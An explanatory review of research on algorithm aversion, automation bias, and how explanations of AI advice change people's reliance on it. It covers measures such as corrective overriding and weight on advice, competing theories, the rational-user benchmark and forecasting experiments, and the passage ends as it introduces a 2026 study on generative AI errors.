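# Algorithm Aversion, Automation Bias and the Effect of Explanations on Reliance on AI

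## What too little and too much reliance mean, and how they are measured

Algorithm aversion and automation bias are opposite errors people make when a computer gives them advice. Algorithm aversion is giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or choosing a less accurate human over it. Automation bias is following an automated aid instead of checking the evidence, and so repeating its errors. Psychologists and engineers were studying both errors decades ago in people who worked with statistical formulas and autopilots. Designers of AI systems now often accompany advice with an explanation of why the system gave it. They hope this will lead users to accept good advice and reject bad advice, but an explanation can also make people more willing to accept any advice, good or bad.

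In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans, each either clear or suspicious, and an AI system suggests an answer for each. The AI is right about 80 scans and wrong about 20. The radiologist accepts or rejects each suggestion, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Radiologist accepts the advice | Radiologist rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 scans) | Correct reading: 72 | Underreliance: 8 |
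| Advice is wrong (20 scans) | Overreliance: 12 | Correct reading: 8 |

Reliance is what a person does with advice. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and overreliance means accepting wrong advice, whatever the cause. The radiologist who rejected eight correct suggestions may dislike computers or may have confidently misread the eight scans, and the table would be the same in either case. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it covers the two cells marked as correct readings.

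### Where the terms come from

The worry about underuse of algorithms goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a later analysis of 136 studies put the average advantage of algorithms at 10%. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces what may be the first scholarly mention of distrust of algorithms to the discussion section of Meehl's book, which describes the scepticism of experts who heard the results.

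The limits of Meehl's finding affect when a person can be called algorithm-averse. Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules outperform human judgment almost by definition when the possible outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable, and success means being right on average over many cases. In other tasks, a person who sets a formula aside is not obviously making a mistake.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished disuse, the neglect of automation that could help, from misuse, which is overreliance on automation. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give an example of disuse in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground.

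The phrase "automation bias" comes from research on cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the errors it can cause into two types. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence. Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, steering while they watched gauges and a map, and gave half of them an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.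 Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68, so a useful aid can cause errors that people would rarely make without it.

Omission errors fit the table of outcomes only if the absence of a warning counts as advice, as it often does in practice. When an AI system marks suspicious areas on scans, for example, an unmarked scan suggests that nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

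"Algorithm aversion" is the most recent of these names for error. Dietvorst and colleagues coined it in 2015 for choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, in experiments that tested how people respond to seeing the algorithm err. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

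### What the final decision shows

In the simplest experimental design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and then decide, so the experimenter has one decision per case.

The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. The radiologist agreed with the AI on 72 + 12 = 84 scans, or 84%. A colleague who accepted all 80 correct suggestions and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones would also have an agreement rate of 84%. But the radiologist ends with 80 correct readings (72 + 8), while the colleague would end with 96 (80 + 16). The agreement rate alone cannot reveal overreliance because it counts accepted correct advice and accepted wrong advice together.

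The solution is to count correct and wrong advice separately. Correct adherence is the share of correct advice that the user accepts. The radiologist accepted 72 of 80 correct recommendations, or 90%, and the colleague accepted 100%. Corrective overriding is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. The radiologist rejected 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%, and the colleague rejected 80%. A rate as low as 40% is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

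### What a first judgement adds

These shares still leave out what the person would have decided without help. Many experimenters therefore ask for a judgement, show the advice, and ask again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a version of it. But people who have to answer first may defend their answer, or may study the case harder than they would if they could already see the AI's answer, so the results may not apply to workplaces that show the advice from the start.

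For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0% means that the person ignored the advice, and 100% means that they adopted it fully. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives a value of 45%. This was the average among people who believed that the advice came from an algorithm. Among those who believed that it came from other people, the average was 30%, equivalent to moving from 143 pounds to 149.

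That gap is algorithm appreciation, but it does not mean that anyone trusted the advice too much. The stranger weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses. Even for advice from one person picked at random, a weight of 50% is generally most accurate, so both groups gave the advice too little weight. Researchers measure appreciation by comparing how people use the same advice under two labels, and aversion by comparing people's behaviour with a standard of accuracy, so one person can show both at once.

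Weight on advice has no value when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it suits numbers better than yes-or-no decisions. For decisions, the experimenter can sort cases by the first judgement. Suppose that the radiologist had read every scan alone before seeing the AI's suggestion:

| Advice | First reading | Scans | Correct final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
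| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The totals match the earlier table, but the 12 cases of overreliance are of two kinds. Six are called negative consultations, because the radiologist had the right answer and gave it up after wrong advice from the AI. In the other six, the radiologist had already made the same mistake and the AI confirmed it.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) base two measures on this distinction. Both exclude cases where the advice matches the person's initial judgement, because no one can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

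relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept against wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice

For the radiologist, relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 8/14, or about 57%. A perfect score is 100% on both. The switch rate is a simpler measure that pools all disagreements. The radiologist switched to the AI's answer in 18 of 34, or 53%. This measure has the same weakness as the agreement rate, since it mixes good changes of mind with bad ones.

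Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Participants therefore abandoned 28.1% of their right judgements when the AI disagreed, so they switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right (29.6%). Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would score about the same. When the influential words were highlighted, participants switched in 30.6% of disagreements where the AI was wrong and 38.9% where it was right. That looks more like an ability to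 tell good advice from bad, although the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

### Why trust is not reliance

None of these measures records what people think of the system. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's view that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from decisions.

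Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic control may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and confidence in one's own skill. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available.

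Trust scores can stay nearly the same while reliance changes. In the hotel-review experiment, the average trust score was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, but the share of mistakes that people corrected rose by nine percentage points with highlighting. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

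Whether high trust or frequent reliance is good or bad depends on how capable the system is. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short. A user with well-calibrated trust can still accept a wrong piece of advice, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes a model as a whole, for instance by ranking the factors that matter most across all of a bank's loan decisions. A local explanation concerns a single piece of advice and can take several forms.

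Feature-based explanations show how much each part of the input contributed to the result. For the hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues coloured words according to how strongly they pushed the classifier towards "genuine" or "fake". The equivalent for a scan is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. Example-based explanations show similar cases with known answers, such as earlier scans with a confirmed diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 more a year.

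Language models have made written explanations easy to produce. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers told ChatGPT that a given review was genuine or that it was deceptive, and asked it to explain why in less than 50 words. Such explanations can point to real clues in the review, but they justify a given answer without showing how a classifier reached it.

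The form of an explanation can affect under-reliance and over-reliance differently. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw feature-based explanations, but abandoned more of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

### Augmentation and synergy

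Measures of reliance describe how a person handles advice. Whether the advice was worth having is a question about the results of the pair. Augmentation means that the human with AI performs better than the human alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementary performance, means that the human with AI performs better than either alone. Writing P for performance, synergy requires

P(human with AI) > max(P(human), P(AI))

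The radiologist's first readings were right on 74 scans, and the final readings were right on 80. This improvement is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone is also right on 80. The colleague's 96 would be synergy if the colleague scores below 96 unaided.

Schemmer and colleagues use synergy as their test of appropriate reliance. Any mix of accepting and rejecting suggestions is appropriate if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. Under the more common definition, each decision is assessed separately, as in the table at the start, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. People cannot always meet this case-by-case standard. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors look exactly like its correct suggestions, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it is more accurate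 on average than the person, and never when it is less accurate. The radiologist, who was right on 74 scans unaided, would then do best to accept every suggestion. This would give 80 correct readings, 20 cases of overreliance and a corrective overriding of 0%. The radiologist also got 80 right by weighing every suggestion. Weighing suggestions helps only if the errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, such as a type of scan that the AI often misreads.

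## Theories of why an explanation can raise or lower reliance

An explanation can raise accuracy by improving a person's judgement of advice or only by making the advice more persuasive, so researchers cannot tell from higher accuracy alone which happened. The arithmetic behind this helps in comparing five theories of how explanations affect reliance.

### How reliance turns into accuracy

Suppose that a task has two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. The advice is right in a share *a* of cases. The person accepts a share *p* of the right advice (correct adherence) and rejects a share *q* of the wrong advice (corrective overriding). Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to a right decision, so

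accuracy = ap + (1 − a)q

With an AI that is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), three people might score as follows.

| | p | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 + 0.12 = 68% |
| Person who accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 + 0.00 = 80% |
| Discriminating user | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.76 + 0.10 = 86% |

The sceptic catches more of the AI's errors than the discriminating user does, but scores 18 points lower. This is because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice here, and the sceptic rejects 30% of the correct advice.

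Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides, each as a share of all cases. A person therefore improves on the AI only by rejecting more wrong suggestions than right ones. Over 100 cases, the sceptic rejects 12 wrong suggestions and 24 right ones, while the discriminating user rejects 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones.

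Now suppose that an explanation merely persuades. It raises acceptance by the same amount *d* for right and wrong advice, so p becomes p + d and q becomes q − d. Accuracy changes by

ad − (1 − a)d = (2a − 1)d

Accepting more of the AI's advice, right and wrong alike, raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If an explanation makes the sceptic accept 20 percentage points more of everything, p (the share of correct advice accepted) rises to 0.9, q (the share of wrong advice rejected) falls to 0.4, and accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, even though the sceptic is no better at recognising errors. The same change would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right exactly half the time, and lower it if the AI were right less often. This is why Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by accuracy alone.

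How often a person agrees with an AI does not determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two cases out of three and a person follows it in two cases out of three. The pair's accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but missing a tumour is worse than ordering a needless second scan. It also works only when there are two possible answers. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and when it is wrong they classify the image themselves. One is 80% accurate unaided and the other 50%, so they score 82% and 55%, although they handle the advice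 equally well.

### Trust calibration

According to Lee and See, people tend to rely on automation they trust, and they base that trust on three kinds of information: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. An explanation of advice mostly concerns how the system works. If it helps users understand the system more accurately, it should raise reliance among those who trust the system too little and lower it among those who trust it too much. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

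Trust can also respond to things that have little to do with a system's capability, and then an explanation pushes users towards overreliance. Lee and See cite research in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. They also report that trust tends to depend on a system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. An implausible explanation for sound advice could similarly reduce trust.

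The amount of information may matter too. *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* notes that some researchers have found that trust rises with transparency, others that the two are unrelated, and others that trust rises and then falls as transparency increases. One reason may be that transparency makes a system seem more effective but also makes people more uncomfortable, as *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust* proposes.

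The difficulty with this theory is that people usually trust a system as a whole but have to decide whether to accept its advice in a single case. A user who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time might accept a random 80% of its advice. Then p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, which gives an accuracy of 68%, no better than the sceptic's. Lee and See address this by describing two properties of trust besides calibration. These are resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An explanation that improved these could raise both p and q. But trust this specific is close to a judgement about each piece of advice, and the theory would then have to explain how the user makes that judgement.

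An explanation can also raise people's trust in an aid without clearly changing how often they follow it. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment in which people judged cases with an automated aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised their average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. They agreed with the aid 88% of the time with the explanation and 86% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and the explanation did not change how often they followed wrong advice.

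### The expectation that machines are nearly perfect

Another theory is that people expect human advisers to make mistakes but expect a computer to be nearly perfect, so one visible error is enough to make them think it is broken. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* summarises forecasting research in which people lost trust in an algorithm very quickly after it made errors, and more slowly in other people who made the same errors.

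A user with this expectation will soon be disappointed. If an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the first five cases is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Explanations can disappoint users sooner because they can reveal flaws even when the answer is right. For example, a classifier may correctly label a hotel review as fake but highlight the word "the" as its main evidence. César Hidalgo, writing for the World Economic Forum (2021), accepts that machines need to be transparent but warns that transparency may bias people against them.

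The expectation that a machine is nearly perfect also encourages overreliance until a flaw appears, because users see little reason to check it. An explanation that makes a wrong answer look reasonable would prolong this overreliance. An explanation that shows users in advance where the system fails might prevent both problems. Lee and See report that people continue to rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault.

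It is unclear how general the reaction is. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, later research has found that responses to algorithmic error vary more than the early experiments implied. They may depend on the task, the user's expertise and whether the user can verify the output. Experience with AI may also matter, because people who have watched chatbots make mistakes for several years may no longer expect perfection.

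### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Borrowing from behavioural economics, they propose that people weigh the effort and likely reward of each strategy, often unconsciously, and pick the one that seems most worthwhile.

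Suppose, as a simplification, that a right answer is worth V, the AI is right with probability a, and checking catches every error. Checking then gains (1 − a)V on average, so it is worthwhile only if the effort is valued at less than that. If a right answer earns $1, checking is worth up to 20 cents of effort when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only one cent when it is right 99% of the time. Some overreliance is therefore reasonable, and it becomes more reasonable as systems improve. Lee and See similarly mention that an operator who sensibly balances the effort of monitoring a machine against the chance of a failure will still miss some failures.

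Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should check more when more is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this pattern in five experiments, most of which tested overreliance in mazes of varying difficulty. Their theory could also explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. In a reading comprehension task, reading the AI's written explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Guessing the calories in a photographed meal is about as hard as guessing and adding up the calories of each ingredient that the AI lists. In such tasks the explanation saves no effort, so accepting the AI's answer still takes the least effort.

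A long or difficult explanation makes overreliance more likely for the same reason. Underreliance is likely when the task feels easy, because people then do it themselves and ignore the AI, even when it would have corrected them.

The theory's weakness is that effort and reward are subjective, so if an explanation fails to help, a theorist can always suppose that checking it took too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly met this objection by estimating how much money the explanations were worth to participants. The theory also deals less with whether checking succeeds than with whether people check at all. A parole officer could study a risk score's main factors for an hour and still not know whether the prisoner will reoffend.

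### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

If an AI reports only whether a maze has a route to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check much more quickly by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because another route may work even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

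Explanations that look alike can differ in how easily they let a user check the AI's answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. In Fok and Weld's other example, the AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The user can find this out only by reading the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task.

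The review illustrates how overreliance can occur when a plausible reason leads a user to accept a wrong answer. Users may also underrely on the model by rejecting a right answer because the reason given for it is bad. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from the start, so the explanation saves no time. Fok and Weld add that for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. Users may still be able to check a justification invented afterwards, but they usually can't check a faithful list of a model's numerical weights.

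To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of task and explanation from published studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this benefit, and in those three it also appeared when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves when the results were already known, and tasks with checkable answers, such as mazes and trivia questions, differ from predicting crime or income in other ways.

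Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the central claim. They prove that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal user who knows how every feature of a case relates to the truth. The explanation is a function of those features and the AI's answer, so someone who already has both and uses them perfectly learns nothing new from it. Explanations can therefore help only because real people fail to use all the information in front of them. Verification is one way to help, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that there are others. A summary of a system's overall accuracy cannot verify any particular answer, but if it shows that the system is unreliable, it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

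The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "verify". Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can reveal a glaring fault, as when a system for detecting lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. But they doubt that explanations reveal such faults often enough to matter, which is an empirical question.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

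People may also take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, whether or not they examine the reasons it gives. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes this risk in medicine, where an explanation can give a false impression of correctness and rigour and make clinicians less vigilant.

If explanations did only this, they would raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, which is the case of pure persuasion in the formula. A meaningless explanation would also work about as well as a real one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan that comes close to testing this. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Compared with the AI's answer alone, heat maps of the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy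 by 10 percentage points (margin of error 7 to 13), and heat maps of random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). These ranges overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from persuading people to accept more of the advice.

An explanation's length can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors' Information Quality on Patients' Intentions* describes an experiment by Gönül and colleagues that used charts of data over time. In that experiment, explanations of four or five lines were more persuasive than ones of about one line.

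An explanation can also suggest that a system is incompetent. Zerilli and colleagues note that poor or confusing explanations can lead to algorithm aversion, but they also warn that too much information can overload people, who then follow the model when it is wrong. Readers of a confusing explanation may reject the model's advice if they blame the system for the confusion, and follow it if they feel unable to judge the explanation themselves.

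This theory cannot by itself explain why the content of an explanation makes some difference. In the experiment by Gönül and colleagues, longer explanations were more persuasive, but so were more informative ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that showing operators the reasoning behind automated advice typically makes them better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, although some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreement. If explanations only signalled competence, they would not help operators reject wrong advice. A meta-analysis described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* is harder to interpret, because transparency raised both accuracy and dependence on the automation. Better judgement could produce that result, but so could persuading people to follow a system that is usually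 right.

### Whether the two failures lie on one scale

Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a spectrum that runs from opposition, an extreme form of algorithm aversion, to loafing, an extreme form of automation bias. They call the ideal midpoint algorithmic vigilance.

The picture fits people's general willingness to accept advice. Anyone who becomes more willing, without becoming a better judge, will reject less right advice and accept more wrong advice. But people in the middle of that scale can do poorly. Suppose people cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept a share *r* of it at random, so that they accept a share p = r of the right advice and reject a share q = 1 − r of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6r. Someone who accepts half the advice scores 50%,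 while a complete loafer, who accepts all of it, scores 80%. Vigilance is better than loafing only if people can tell right advice from wrong, and that ability can vary separately from their willingness to accept advice.

A simple measure of that ability is the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that a person accepts. The sceptic accepts 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. The persuasive explanation raises these shares to 90% and 60%, so the gap stays at 30 points. The discriminating user has a gap of 45 points, and the person who accepts everything has a gap of zero. Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, where they separate a person's sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from their readiness to say yes.

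The same person can rely on an AI both too little and too much. In 100 cases, the sceptic rejects 24 right suggestions, which is underreliance, and accepts 8 wrong ones, which is overreliance. Telling the sceptic to trust the AI more would reduce the underreliance but increase the overreliance.

Experiments have found both kinds of change. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared different roles for an AI adviser. When the AI played devil's advocate, prompting people to question its advice, overreliance fell and underreliance rose. This fits a single scale of reliance, on which reducing one error increases the other. Casting the AI as an analyser reduced both errors when its performance was low, which does not fit a single scale. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones.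 Trust that came mainly from the system's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency increased the number of correct rejections.

Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. They cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

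Zerilli and colleagues argue more convincingly that reducing aversion will matter more in the long term than reducing excessive appreciation. When an AI is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in the share of correct advice people accept is worth as much as a four-point rise in the share of wrong advice they reject. At 95%, it is worth a 19-point rise. This holds only if all errors are equally harmful, and a single accepted error can be disastrous in medicine or aviation. Zerilli and colleagues also suggest that information about a system's accuracy and confidence may be more useful than explanations.

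### The rational-user benchmark

Fok and Weld object to the definition used so far, which counts any acceptance of advice that turns out to be wrong as overreliance. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under this definition, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, a loan officer who accepted both recommendations relied appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although nothing could have distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

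Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to measure how much can be gained by combining a person's judgement with an AI's. They imagine a rational user who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. This user always picks the answer more likely to be right. The user's expected score is the benchmark, because nobody choosing between the two answers could expect to do better. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better on average. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the two can add.

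In the previous section's invented example, the radiologist's first reading and the AI were both right on 60 of 100 scans, both wrong on 6, and in disagreement on 34. Suppose that image quality affects which one is right when they disagree.

| Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp scans (24) | 18 | 6 |
| Blurred scans (10) | 2 | 8 |

The baseline is the 80 correct readings that come from always following the AI. A rational user would follow the AI on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, for 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 correct readings. The actual radiologist got 80, and so gained none of the six possible extra readings.

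Guo and colleagues divide such a loss into two parts. The radiologist switched to the AI's answer in 18 of the 34 disagreements (53%), while the rational user would switch in 24 (71%). A rational user limited to 18 switches would make them all on sharp scans, for an expected score of 83. The 3-point fall from 86 to 83 is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The other 3 points, from 83 to 80, are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

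On this definition the radiologist underrelies on the AI, because 53% is below 71%. Counting case by case suggested the opposite, with 12 instances of overreliance and 8 of underreliance. Guo and colleagues observe that this contradiction occurs in real research, where a team that performs worse than its AI seems to rely on it too little, yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting wrong advice.

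The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding synergy. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained very little from the participants' judgements. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because a pattern in the data may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

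The most important result from Guo and colleagues concerns an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve performance because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from participants misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show when an AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to adjust people's overall trust in it.

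## Experiments with unexplained advice

Researchers need to know how people treat unexplained advice before they can tell what an explanation changes. Laboratory experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, people turn down a model that would have earned them more money, while in others they follow an aid that contradicts an instrument they know to be accurate. Much of the difference comes from what the experimenters let people see and do.

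### Betting on a model or on oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the five experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, in which a total of 2,367 participants had to place a bet. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of information.

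In the first study, the experimenters randomly divided 361 people into four groups. The control group saw no forecasts. The second group made forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result after each. The third saw the model's forecasts for 15 students with the true results, and the fourth made its own forecasts and saw the model's as well. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

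The model was the better bet for every group in every study. In the paid stage of the first study, its forecasts were off by an average of 22.1 percentiles, and the participants' by 26.6. Betting on the model was worth an average of $1.78, and betting on oneself $1.38. In the larger airline study, participants' forecasts were off by 8.3 ranks, almost twice the model's 4.3.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human forecasts. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, yet the group was among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model do better, the drop remained statistically significant in three of the four studies, but not in the smaller airline study (p = 0.11). People who saw their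 own, larger errors did not become significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

Confidence ratings from the first study, on a five-point scale, follow the same pattern.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

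Dietvorst and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In all four studies, part of the effect of seeing the model perform passed through lower confidence in the model, but they found no such path through confidence in the human forecaster. But participants gave these ratings after placing their bets, so some may have rated the model poorly to justify their choice. Lower confidence also doesn't fully explain the bets, because most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human even though they were about equally confident in both.

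These results partly support the theory that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6.0 correctly. They also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting to get 16.7 right and getting 2.2. Every group in that study thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, so people did not bet on a human because they thought only a human could be perfect. Among people who thought a perfect forecast was more likely from the model, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

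Pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole cause either. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger from the first study, and those who had seen the model err were again less likely to choose it. Pride may still add to the effect, because people bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares separate experiments. In another study, when the experimenters paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less.

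### Do errors put people off generative AI?

A regression formula's predictions are off by some amount, while a chatbot or image generator may fail completely at one request and succeed at the next. It may also fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks discourage people from using the AI more than failures on hard tasks do.

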